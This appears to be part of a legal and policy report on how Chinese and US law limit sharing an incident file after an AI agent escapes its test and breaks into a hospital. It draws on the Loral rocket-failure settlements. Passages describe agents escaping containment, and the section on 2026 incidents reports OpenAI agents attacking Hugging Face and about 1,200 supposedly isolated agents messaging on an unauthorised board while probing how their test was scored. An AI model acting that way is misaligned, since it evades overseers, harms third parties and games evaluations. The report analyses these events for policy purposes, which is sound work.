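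Article 29 of the 2025 rules bars officials from classifying anything that the public needs to know widely or whose spread they can no longer control. The American hospital has already seen its systems fail, so Chinese officials cannot control knowledge of the attack, and the bare fact of it (item 1) should stay outside the law.

The rest of the file is less safe to share, because information can become secret after the developer has shared it. When a matter fits the law's definition but no list mentions it, officials must give it a provisional level and protect it. They then have ten working days to report it, and the secrecy administration has ten more to decide, under Article 25 of the State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024). A new kind of AI accident could well go through this procedure, which can take four weeks. A higher body can also classify what a lower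 one left unclassified (Article 49 of the 2025 rules).

If investigators suspect a leak, they ask the secrecy administration whether the material was secret. It has 30 days to answer, or 60 with an extension, not counting time spent consulting experts (Article 63 of the regulations). A developer that sent its logs abroad in good faith might not learn whether officials consider them secret until a criminal case is under way.

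Harmless data can also become secret when combined. Article 35 of the 2025 rules requires officials to protect merged data that reach a precision or scale at which a leak could do harm, even if no list covers them. If the agent had also passed through Chinese networks on its way to the hospital, a map of its route compiled from network logs could be secret even if none of the individual logs were.

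Under Article 44 of the regulations, officials who want to share a secret abroad must assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement with the foreign recipient and see that the recipient keeps to it. A ministry could arrange this in advance with an American department, but it could hardly do so with a hospital in an afternoon. Publication is quicker. When a body decides to publish something it kept confidential while handling it, official publication itself ends the secrecy (Article 20 of the law). If a Chinese ministry posted a notice about the agent, the hospital could read it the same day, but the notice would also be available to anyone hoping to copy the attack.

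Chinese law also provides for disciplining officials who classify too much or too little, if the consequences are serious (Article 58). American critics of overclassification have asked for a similar rule. Nothing published shows how often Chinese officials face discipline for needless secrecy.

### What do "work secrets" and the espionage law add?

Article 64 of the 2024 law requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information below the level of a state secret whose leakage would still have some adverse effect. Article 73 of the regulations requires each central body to define work secrets for its own sector, and officials responsible for a serious leak face discipline. A ministry's draft notice about the accident and the minutes of its call with the developer could both be work secrets.

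Analysts interviewed by Radio Free Asia (Jing, 2024) expected the work secrets category to deter foreign investors, already nervous after police raided the consultancies Mintz Group and Bain in 2023. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* disagrees, noting that the rules apply mainly to government agencies and related bodies, and that China's Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets. The wording of Article 64 supports this reading. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the amendments mainly affect agencies and companies with access to secrets, but that multinationals dealing with them should take care.

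The limit on officials matters most for the incident channel, because a Chinese official may need approval to answer an American question even when the answer contains no state secret.

The Counter-Espionage Law poses a greater risk to company staff. Article 4 of the revised law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), defines espionage to include illegally providing foreigners with state secrets, intelligence, or other documents, data, materials or items that bear on national security and interests. The article applies when any foreign institution, organisation or individual, not just a spy agency, instigates the act or colludes in it. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in the most serious cases.

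A hospital that asks for logs to repair its systems is very unlikely to be instigating espionage. The word "illegal" should also exclude transfers that other laws allow. But to rely on that exclusion, the developer has to be right about all those other laws, and a mistake about a data rule could expose an employee to the far more serious accusation of espionage.

### Which foreign recipients does Article 36 cover?

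Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so the rule covers every log and email a developer stores in China. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) also reads the rule as not limited to sensitive categories.

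The law does not define "judicial or law enforcement body". Courts, prosecutors and the FBI clearly qualify. Regulators are harder to place, because the Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, can include administrative enforcement. *“法律战”旋涡中的执法跨境调取数据* (洪, 2021) uses the term in this wide sense, for data requests in both administrative enforcement and criminal justice. On that reading, Article 36 covers any agency that can investigate and fine companies.

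| Foreign recipient | Does Article 36 cover it? |
|---|---|
| FBI, prosecutors, courts | Yes |
| Regulators with powers to investigate and fine, such as BIS or the EU's AI Office | Probably |
| CISA | Unclear: its main job is cyber-defence, but it has some power to demand information |
| CAISI, or the UK AI Security Institute | Probably not, since neither prosecutes or fines anyone |
| The hospital, a software maker, another AI company | No, but the answer is unclear if it receives the data under a court's rules |

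A safety institute is therefore a better recipient than a regulator, as long as it does not pass on what it receives. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, as is BIS, which enforces export controls, so a careful Chinese lawyer would want a written promise that CAISI will not share the logs with BIS.

Article 36 does not stop the developer from sending its logs to the hospital, because a foreign company is not a judicial or law enforcement body. Jones Day points out that the law leaves open whether approval is needed when a private party collects the data for a court case. If the hospital's patients sue, their lawyers will ask for these logs, so the developer may hesitate to create copies in America.

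The ban also seems to cover a company that approaches the FBI unasked. Article 36 covers foreign requests in one sentence and the ban in the next, which does not mention a request. But the ban applies only to data stored in China, so if the agent ran on rented servers in Singapore, its wording does not cover the logs there.

Giving information orally is a more doubtful way around the restriction. According to CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), witness testimony is generally not "data" under the law, while documents and electronic records are. An engineer who describes an incident to the FBI from memory might therefore not breach Article 36. But Article 4 of China's 2018 International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law separately forbids people in China to give foreign countries evidence or assistance in criminal cases without consent.

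The fine for breaching Article 36 is 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about $770,000 when the law was new) if the consequences are serious. The authorities can also close the business. Under Article 45, a company that fails to deal with and report a data security incident faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million in serious cases. On paper, the fines for giving the FBI records without permission are at least twice as high as those for failing to report the incident at home.

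Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains almost the same ban for personal information, so a firm needs approval under both laws to hand over the names and accounts in a log.

### Which records need clearance before they leave China?

When the recipient is a hospital or a company, whether the data may leave China depends largely on whether they include "important data" or personal information. Important data are data whose misuse could directly endanger things such as national security, the economy or public health. Under Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends any important data abroad. The assessment can take 45 working days after the regulator accepts the application, which is too slow for an emergency.

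Authorities publish some lists of the data covered. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) lists, for the car industry, traffic flows, the operation of an area's charging networks, and video from outside a vehicle that shows faces or number plates. If a Chinese self-driving system caused a crash and a foreign safety institute wanted to see the footage, it could need an assessment even if nothing in it seemed strategic.

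In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration relaxed the system. A company no longer has to treat data as important for this purpose unless an authority has told it that the data is important or has published a list that includes it. This helps the developer in the mirror case, because an authority probably won't have listed the logs of an agent that escaped very recently.

The 2024 provisions also exempt personal information that has to be sent abroad in an emergency to protect people's life, health or property. This removes the need for an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, but it does not cover important data or override Article 36. A second exemption covers personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sends out again without mixing in Chinese data. If the agent copied American patients' records to a server in China, the developer could use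 this second exemption to return them, although the drafters were presumably thinking of outsourced data processing rather than a break-in.

In the original case, the server records the Chinese hospital would send to the American developer contain patients' health information, which Chinese law treats as sensitive. The hospital could use the emergency exemption for the data the repair requires, and Article 36 would not apply because the developer is a private company. The same rules would apply if American engineers logged in remotely, because the Cyberspace Administration of China's official question-and-answer sheet, *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, counts foreign access to data stored in China as sending the data abroad.

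### Whom must a company tell about a flaw or an incident?

Three Chinese agencies issued rules on security flaws in network products in July 2021. Article 7 requires a product's maker to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules only encourage other people who find a flaw to report it.

Article 9 normally bars those other people from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix. It also bars them from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any overseas organisation or individual except the maker. If an American company makes the remote-access program, the Chinese developer can send the company the full description at once, but cannot safely send it to the hospital, to CAISI or to another AI laboratory. The hospital has to wait for the maker's fix or act on a bare warning to disconnect the program.

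Article 9 could be read more narrowly, because it opens by addressing people who look for or collect flaws and release them to the public. An AI company whose agent found a flaw by accident, and which wants to warn one victim privately, could argue that the article does not apply. Most company lawyers would be reluctant to rely on this untested argument.

The two-day rule also means that if the maker of the flawed program is Chinese, the American developer's private notice will reach a Chinese ministry within two days, possibly before any user has a fix. Microsoft suggested in 2022, based mainly on timing, that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws partly because of this reporting duty. The possibility still gives an American company a reason to hold back details that the maker needs.

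Separate measures, in force since 1 November 2025, govern cybersecurity incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident to the authorities within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Both must also file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. In the original case, a large Chinese hospital would probably have told its government before the American developer had finished reading the logs. In the mirror case, it is doubtful that the measures oblige the developer to tell Beijing anything, because its own systems may be working normally and the damage is abroad.

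The State Council's network data security regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*), in force since 2025, partly fill this gap. Article 10 requires a company that finds a security defect in its own product or service to tell users and the authorities, and to do so within 24 hours if the defect endangers national security or the public interest. An agent that escapes its test environment arguably has such a defect. It is unclear whether harm to an American hospital would count as harm to the public interest in China.

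The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments also widened the provision on foreign offenders, which had concerned attacks on critical infrastructure. Chinese authorities can now freeze the assets of overseas organisations whose activities seriously harm China's cybersecurity. An American developer that reports its agent's break-in could supply the evidence for such a sanction.

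China's planning for AI emergencies has so far been mostly domestic. In early 2025 the leadership revised the national emergency plan and included AI among the risks that officials should monitor. The same year, a standards committee published a guide on responding to security incidents in generative AI services. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged countries to set up early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University's security-studies centre, sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where companies and universities understand the systems but governments have the power to manage a crisis.

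### What do Chinese export controls add?

The Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use and military items and the technical data about them. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply when a Chinese company gives a covered item or data to a foreigner without sending it abroad. Officials have up to 45 working days to decide on a licence for a dual-use item.

Two ministries also keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The 2020 revision, which drew attention mostly for adding voice-interface and content-recommendation technology, also added methods of finding software flaws and of writing and planting malicious code. A description of one flaw is probably not such a method, but the agent's reasoning about how it searched for flaws (item 5) could be, and so could a detailed account of how the developer trained it to do so (item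 6). For a restricted technology, the first stage of licensing alone may take 30 working days. The ministries have revised the catalogue since 2020, so the developer has to check the current edition.

### The mirror case, item by item

The table assumes a private Chinese developer with no classified contracts.

| Item | Can the developer send it to the American hospital? | Main Chinese obstacle |
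|---|---|---|
| 1. Fact, time and place | Yes | Secrecy law, if officials can still control who knows |
| 2. Addresses and traces | Usually | Personal information in the traces |
| 3. Unpatched flaw | Not safely before a fix is public; the maker can have it at once | Article 9 of the 2021 rules |
| 4. Exploit code | Very risky | Limits on attack tools in the 2021 rules; technology catalogue |
| 5. Logs and transcripts | In part | Article 9, where the logs reveal the flaw; data rules; technology catalogue |
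| 6. Training and containment failure | A general account, yes; detailed methods may need a licence | Technology catalogue |
| 7. The model itself | Yes if the weights are already public; otherwise uncertain | Export control |
| 8. State security assessment | No | Secrecy law; Counter-Espionage Law |

Items 3 and 5 are hard to separate. The developer could cut the flaw out of the logs, but that would remove the lines showing how the agent got in, which the hospital's engineers most want to read.

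Sending the file to the FBI changes most of these answers, because each record stored in China then needs approval. The formal route for a criminal case is the mutual legal assistance treaty that China and the United States signed in 2000. *中国颁布刑事司法协助新规，助力跨境刑事涉案资产追索* (廖, 2024) describes the detailed rules that seven Chinese bodies issued in April 2024 for such requests. China's help can include taking evidence and arranging for witnesses to testify. This process is for prosecutions and recovering stolen assets, and it normally takes months. Article 36 also lets Chinese authorities answer foreign requests on the basis of equality and reciprocity where no treaty applies.

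The incident channel would avoid part of the problem, because if a Chinese ministry sends the alert, the state decides to disclose the information and the developer gives its data only to its own government. Chinese law therefore favours the government-to-government route, while under American law the simplest legal way to share most of the file is for the company to write to the hospital directly.

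A Chinese diplomat using the channel would still need the agreement of the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before sending item 3 or 5. The Cyberspace Administration runs the data assessments, and the industry ministry receives the reports of flaws. Both were supporting agencies at the first AI dialogue, in 2024, where the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

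Public warnings are the other route that needs no foreign counterpart. Article 23 of the Data Security Law requires the authorities to publish timely warnings when a data security incident occurs. Chinese bodies already publicise problems in foreign AI products. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. A similar public notice about a Chinese agent would reach the American hospital without approval under Article 36, though officials would first have to review the text for secrets.

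### How do Chinese scholars defend the rules, and what do critics say?

The main Chinese defence is that every large state wants to reach data abroad and to protect its own from foreign investigators. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor (cited above as 洪), calls these aims "taking" and "blocking" and compares how the United States, the EU and China pursue them. His comparison makes Article 36 look less unusual, since American law lets courts order American companies to hand over data they store in other countries. Chinese practitioners accept foreign lawyers' term "blocking statutes", meaning laws that stop companies from obeying foreign demands, and Chen (2025) lists Article 36 under that label in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

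Hong does criticize China's approach, which he says mostly follows an older idea of sovereignty that ties data to physical territory. Xu Ke, another Beijing law professor, wants security and free movement of data to limit each other. *自由与安全* (许, 2021) argues that China should keep control of important data but also, on the principle of reciprocity, give other countries a regular channel for requesting Chinese data. Both articles discuss drafts of the law. The final text mentions reciprocity but does not set up the channel.

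Chinese views on AI incidents also stress reciprocity. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours mutual exchange of incident reports and evaluation methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A Chinese ministry deciding whether to approve the release of item 5 may therefore first ask what American officials would send if the roles were reversed. It might find the answer unsatisfactory because the United States limits the sharing of classified assessments with China.

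Foreign lawyers object more to the laws' uncertainty than to their aims. Jones Day noted in 2021 that Article 36 does not explain how to obtain approval. It also does not name the competent authority or set a deadline. The Personal Information Protection Law has the same gaps. A company therefore cannot tell whether a phone call to a ministry is enough.

Published enforcement cases do little to clarify what a Chinese company may tell a foreign regulator. Jones Day mentions an investigation that the Cyberspace Administration opened in July 2021 into a large Chinese technology company, partly over data it had given to foreign authorities. The company was Didi, a ride-hailing firm that had just listed its shares in New York. A year later the regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan. It publicly described violations involving personal information but withheld its national security findings because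 they were sensitive.

No well-known penalty under Article 36 involves a company that sent accident records abroad. This may be because officials tolerate such transfers, because they punish them privately, or because companies are too cautious to make any. The public record fits all three explanations, which imply very different risks for the developer in the mirror case. Published cases also don't show whether an authority has ever approved a transfer within hours, so a developer whose agent is loose in an American hospital on a Saturday night would have to guess which office to call.

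## Has the law ever stopped or punished the sharing of accident findings?

Unlike China, the United States has a well-known case of companies being penalized for sharing accident findings with foreigners. In 2002 and 2003, Loral, Hughes and Boeing agreed to settlements worth $52 million, mainly because engineers had helped China work out why its rockets crashed. The case is the closest precedent for an AI developer that wants to share a diagnosis with a rival country. It arose under the arms regulations (ITAR) rather than the EAR, and China received the findings before anyone in the US government objected.

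### What did the engineers send to China?

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket tipped over as it left the launch pad at Xichang in south-western China. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. The rocket hit a hillside after 22 seconds, and the explosion destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. Most of the public detail comes from the Cox Report (1999), by a House of Representatives select committee chaired by Christopher Cox.

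Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures. In March they told the Chinese side that they would cover the next launch only after a final report on the cause and an independent review of it. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, asked a senior Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, the rival satellite maker Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with several retired experts. The group met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto in April and in Beijing a week later.

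The Chinese investigators blamed the unit that measures the rocket's orientation. They thought a wire in its inner frame had repeatedly lost contact and reconnected, which would explain why the rocket swerved three times. Lim's committee was not convinced, because the Chinese tests had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and the theory did not explain why a sensor on another part, the follow-up frame, had sent a flat signal throughout. The committee thought a single break, with no reconnection, was more plausible. Its report of about 200 pages identified two other places where the fault might lie and recommended tests for each. It also gave advice on quality control and raised concerns about safety at the launch site.

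Loral faxed a draft to China Great Wall on 7 May and the final version, without attachments, on 10 May. Ten days later the Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. Within a month they had traced the crash to bad joints in one of the frame's power amplifiers. By April 1997 they had announced 44 corrective actions, including scrapping the remaining amplifiers from the same batch.

Loral had no licence for any of this, and several of its staff knew it. On 11 April an outside member of the company's security committee said that the State Department should see any report before the Chinese did. The others agreed, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim. On 22 April Loral's technology control manager told the review committee at its first meeting that it had no licence. He said afterwards that there had not been time to get one. On 10 May the export control manager told the committee's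 secretary that the report could not go out without State Department approval. The secretary said he understood, but faxed the report to Beijing the same day.

The government found out about the fax when Robert Kovac, an export analyst at the Defense Department, read about it in *Space News* in mid-May and called Loral to ask about its licence. The State Department then told both companies to stop, and the committee never held the meeting it had planned for June.

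### Why did a crash report need a licence?

The ITAR treat rockets as weapons. They control technical data about rockets and "defense services", meaning help that an American gives a foreigner with designing, repairing or operating an item on the US Munitions List. These controls applied even though the rocket was Chinese.

Sharing findings can require a licence even when all the information is public. The Cox Report gives the example of an encyclopaedia article. Anyone may hand one to a foreigner, but an experienced engineer who brings the same article into a technical discussion may be performing a service that needs a licence, because she is choosing what matters and steering the discussion. Loral's technology control manager had wrongly told the review committee that it could freely discuss public information. In the U.S. State Department's *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of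 State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc.*, the company accepted that the rule applies even when a service relies entirely on public information.

Loral's existing licences also ruled out the work. Its licence for technical data on Intelsat 708 forbade any assistance that might help China improve its rockets. Two more licences, which Loral received in January and February 1996 for later launches, expressly excluded failure analysis.

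In the U.S. State Department's *State Department Daily Press Briefing* (2003), a reporter asked the department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, what was wrong with answering an insurance company's questions. Boucher replied that the companies had to keep to the conditions of their licences. Hughes and Boeing later conceded that they had needed a licence to give the failure analysis to insurers as well as to Chinese nationals.

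Applying for a licence in time would probably not have helped, because the Defense Department wrote in August 1996 that it would have recommended refusing one. If everyone at Loral had followed the rules, the law would very likely have kept the findings from China altogether.

This precedent applies only partly to AI, because the EAR generally do not control services. An American engineer who helps a Chinese laboratory find out why its own civilian agent escaped is therefore usually in a much better legal position than Lim was. If the agent is a military system on the Munitions List, her position is close to his, and she could need a licence even for a conversation based entirely on published papers.

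### Did the advice do any harm?

US agencies disagreed about this for two years. In June 1996 the CIA told the State Department that the committee's report gave away no significant missile technology and raised no proliferation concern. The CIA had reviewed only that report, and only for those risks. In August the Defense Department found a potential for "moderate harm" and listed 18 violations. The State Department concluded in March 1997 that the information could significantly improve the reliability of the rocket's guidance system. Two months later the Defense Department's technology security office also predicted improvements to Chinese ballistic missiles.

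An interagency team tried to reconcile these views in 1998. It thought the report might have helped China find the true fault more quickly. Its greatest technical worry was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, a skill they could apply to any missile. But it thought this guidance system was an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles. Cox's committee answered that the system was one of those China could adapt for a new mobile missile, but conceded that the system would need strengthening and that China would probably prefer a better one if it had it.

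Loral maintained that no harm had come of it. In a May 1998 statement, recorded in *China*, Kan's (2003) chronology for the Congressional Research Service, the company said that the Chinese alone had found the cause, which it described as a defective solder joint and a "low-tech" matter. The dates make it hard to believe that the Chinese found the cause alone. They had ruled out the follow-up frame at the Beijing meetings, but began testing it ten days after the final report arrived.

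There is good evidence that the committee sped up the diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that it improved any missile. The evidence about missiles consists of officials' judgments about what Chinese engineers could do with what they had learned. Kan notes that China reported 28 successful launches in a row after the failures, but those launches followed 44 repairs and a great deal of Chinese work. Politics made a calm assessment harder, because the press had linked the case to a sanctions waiver for a later Loral satellite, and Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996.

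The interagency team also observed that the advice could have prevented further failures of rockets with the same guidance system. This would have benefited people living near the launch site, where the last failure had destroyed a village, but the agencies saw it as part of the damage because a more reliable rocket might mean a more reliable missile. An AI incident report could create a similar conflict. An account of why an agent escaped helps a Chinese laboratory contain its next agent, and a laboratory that can contain its agents can also build more capable ones with less risk.

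### What did the companies pay?

The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation but ended it without prosecuting Loral, The Washington Times (2002) reported. In January 2002 the company settled with the State Department for $20 million without admitting or denying the allegations. It owed $14 million in cash, almost all in instalments over seven years, and had to spend $6 million on compliance, including $2 million already spent. Customs officials called the fine the largest a company had ever paid under the Arms Export Control Act, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Loral arms technology exports lead to $20 million government fine*.

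Other consequences may have hurt Loral more. The State Department had not let it export anything on the Munitions List to China since December 1998. The settlement also placed an outside official at the company to oversee its dealings with China and the former Soviet Union, and allowed the department to audit it on site for four years.

Hughes and Boeing settled a year later, in March 2003, for $32 million. Boeing had bought the satellite business from Hughes in 2000, four years after the review, and Boeing (2003) first responded to the charges by pointing out that the events took place under different management. The State Department had sent both companies a letter with 123 charges. These covered the 1996 crash, an earlier one in January 1995 and other satellite dealings with China, so the settlement covered more than the crash review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes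 to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*, the companies faced up to $60 million in fines, and Boeing risked a three-year ban on some exports. The State Department's statement, which SpaceNews published, says that $20 million of the settlement was a cash penalty and $12 million was for compliance, with $4 million of that credited for past spending.

In June 1996, Hughes told the government that its employees had exported nothing without authorisation. In the joint statement on the settlement (Boeing, 2003), the two companies accepted full responsibility and expressed regret, "notwithstanding Hughes' prior public comments to the contrary".

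Hughes's part in the 1995 investigation shows that an official's approval may not protect a company that shares accident findings. Hughes wanted to tell the Chinese that the rocket's fairing, the cover around the satellite, had failed. It asked the Commerce Department, which then had partial authority over satellites, and an official there approved the message because he assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite. It was part of the rocket, which was under the State Department's authority, and the Cox Report found that Hughes's managers knew this. The official later acknowledged his mistake, but the 2002 charges still covered the aftermath of that launch. An AI developer that relied on informal approval from CAISI would be taking a similar risk, because CAISI does not grant export licences.

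In a third case, Lockheed Martin agreed in 2000 to pay $13 million over an engineering assessment of a Long March motor that it had given to a satellite company partly owned by the Chinese government, according to the Arms Control Association. The rocket had twice failed to deliver satellites properly in 1992, so a customer had reason to want the assessment.

Congress reacted to the affair by moving satellite licences back from the Commerce Department to the State Department from March 1999. Kan reports that, as of late 2003, China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000. The change left American companies with far fewer Chinese launch accidents to investigate, whether or not Congress intended this.

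### Did a licence rule hold back the Dutch bird flu paper?

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2011 he submitted a paper on the work to the American journal *Science*. The paper described a dangerous method, but it was also a kind of warning, because it identified mutations that health authorities could look for in wild viruses. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript out of the European Union was an export of dual-use technology and required a licence.

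Fouchier applied for the licence under protest and received it on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June. Most of the delay came from an American biosecurity advisory board, which had asked the authors and the journal in December 2011 to leave out key details and accepted a revised version only at the end of March.

Erasmus went to court, arguing that it should never have needed an export licence. EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but in September 2013 the district court in Haarlem read both exemptions narrowly and ruled for the government, reasoning in part that the research had a practical aim. In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on a procedural ground. Because Erasmus had received the licence it applied for, it had nothing left to contest, and the court did not decide whether the licence had been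 necessary.

The licence requirement therefore delayed Fouchier by some weeks at most. The legal uncertainty it exposed is more serious. There is still no final ruling on whether the research exemption lets a European evaluator send a journal or a foreign ministry the transcript of a chatbot explaining how to alter a virus. The evaluator might not have the months that Fouchier had to argue the point.

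### How did NASA handle a collision warning from China?

The Wolf Amendment, a condition Congress has attached to NASA's funding since 2011, bars the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation or coordination with China or Chinese companies. NASA can proceed if a law authorises the activity, or if it certifies to Congress 30 days in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology or data. The restriction is broader than export control because even a meeting with no technical discussion can breach it.

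At a space congress in Sydney in early October 2025, Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said that China's space agency had just contacted NASA about a possible collision between a Chinese satellite and a NASA one. The Chinese agency proposed moving its own satellite while NASA's held its course. Drew said this had never happened before. For years, NASA had been the one to contact the Chinese, telling them to hold still while it manoeuvred.

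NASA presumably treats warnings of possible collisions as routine safety messages that the amendment does not prevent, since a collision may be days away and the amendment requires 30 days' notice to Congress. It took a similar position in early 2021, when it exchanged orbital data with the Chinese space agency to keep their spacecraft at Mars apart. NASA described this as a limited exchange consistent with good practice among satellite operators.

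The contents of the warning made this easier, because a position, a time and an offer to move do not help anyone build a satellite. In the incident file, only item 1 and most of item 2 are as harmless. The Sydney episode shows that two rival agencies can pass on a bare warning under a very restrictive law, but it is poor evidence that they could have exchanged an explanation of why a satellite had gone off course.

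### How long did the AI incidents of 2026 take to come out?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives 20 July as the day the company found that its own agents were the likely attackers. OpenAI could not have warned anyone in the first week because it had not yet connected the attack with its own test.

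OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August, 37 days after tracing the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same day, with considerable technical detail. METR found that the attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. It also examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

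Export law is a poor explanation for those 37 days. Hugging Face is an American company, so OpenAI could brief it without exporting anything, except perhaps to Hugging Face's foreign staff. Much of the time must have gone into reading the messages. Once OpenAI and METR had published their reports, anyone could read them, including engineers in Beijing.

Notification was slower in the Australian case. The Australian government heard about the June intrusion into its Medicare statistics service on 10 September, between ten and fifteen weeks later. Because the victim was a foreign government, export law could in principle have mattered. But OpenAI could lawfully have reported the basic facts and most of the technical account on the first day, and held back any details that might need a licence.

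Secrecy law is an even weaker explanation, because it doesn't normally cover a company's own findings, and the Australian government could hardly have objected to learning about an intrusion into its own system.

That leaves the ordinary reasons for silence, and choosing among them depends mostly on when OpenAI first understood what its model had done. If it noticed only in September, its monitoring was at fault, and no change to export law would have sped up the warning. If it knew in June, somebody decided to wait. A company in that position may want to finish its investigation first, and OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patients' records implies that it searched for some. It may also fear lawsuits, since admitting that its model entered a government system gives claimants and prosecutors a starting point. Reputation matters too, especially for a company that sells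 to governments. Commercial secrecy is a good explanation for leaving logs out of a notice, but a weaker one for holding back a bare notice, which reveals nothing about how the model works.

One legal fear does fit the timing, because the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic its letter on 12 June. Any American developer that discovered a break-in by its own model that summer therefore knew how officials might respond to the news. This may have influenced OpenAI, but that is a guess.

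### When do people hold back more than the law requires?

When a lawyer stops a warning inside a company, there is usually no public record of it, so the known examples of excessive caution come from events where someone noticed an exclusion and complained.

In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center turned away Chinese nationals who wanted to attend a conference on the Kepler space telescope, citing the Wolf Amendment. Several American astronomers announced a boycott. Congressman Frank Wolf, who wrote the amendment, then told NASA in a letter that it restricted bilateral dealings and did not cover a conference of this kind, and the agency reversed the decision.

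The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes many engineering journals, made a similar mistake in 2019. Soon after the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE told its editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. It withdrew the instruction a few days later, after the department clarified how the rules applied to the IEEE's publishing.

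These were clear errors, and officials corrected them quickly because the exclusions were public. Two cases involving security flaws are harder to judge and closer to the situation of the incident file.

In September 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international network for sharing information about attacks and flaws, suspended Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, because of the same listing. The Commerce Department had already issued a temporary licence that let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment. But the licence was narrow, and members of the forum discuss much else, including attacks on other companies' products. The forum's lawyers may have been right that some of its ordinary exchanges needed permission.

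In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of a Tokyo contest in which researchers demonstrate flaws in mobile phones and the sponsor reports them to the manufacturers. It cited the legal complications of the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, which Japan had put into force. The company's caution was reasonable given the wording of the controls at the time, because the exemption for disclosing vulnerabilities was not added until December 2017. This is probably the best public example of export control interfering with the repair of software.

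Loral had a reason to take the risk that these organisations avoided. It had to decide by 10 May 1996 whether to launch another of its satellites, Mabuhay, on a Chinese rocket, and Lim had promised the Chinese the committee's preliminary findings by then. The report went out that day, over the objections of the company's own export staff. An AI developer that needs to warn a foreign hospital has no sale that depends on the warning, so when its lawyers are unsure, nobody in the company has much reason to overrule them.

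## Which existing exceptions could carry an urgent warning?

US law has several exceptions that a lawyer could rely on to approve an urgent warning. Together, they would let the developer in the incident file tell the hospital nearly everything it needs within a day. They help much less when the recipient is a Chinese ministry, a software maker on the Entity List, or a laboratory that only wants to learn from the accident. They also lift only American restrictions, so a Chinese hospital that sends its own records back must still comply with Chinese rules.

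### Can the developer simply publish its findings?

Publication frees more information than any other route. Under eCFR's *Published*, the EAR section on the subject, unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once someone makes them public without restricting further sharing. Posting them on an open website is enough. The section requires no permission or notice, and the recipient's name and country no longer matter. For example, a software maker on the Entity List can read a public advisory about its own product that the AI developer would need a licence to email to it.

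Attackers can read the advisory too, so publishing the flaw in the remote-access program (item 3) does more harm than good until the maker has issued a fix. Even then, some risk remains because many users install fixes late. The traces that the agent left (item 2) are safer to publish because attackers can learn little from them. Other hospitals need them at once, so the developer could post them on the first day.

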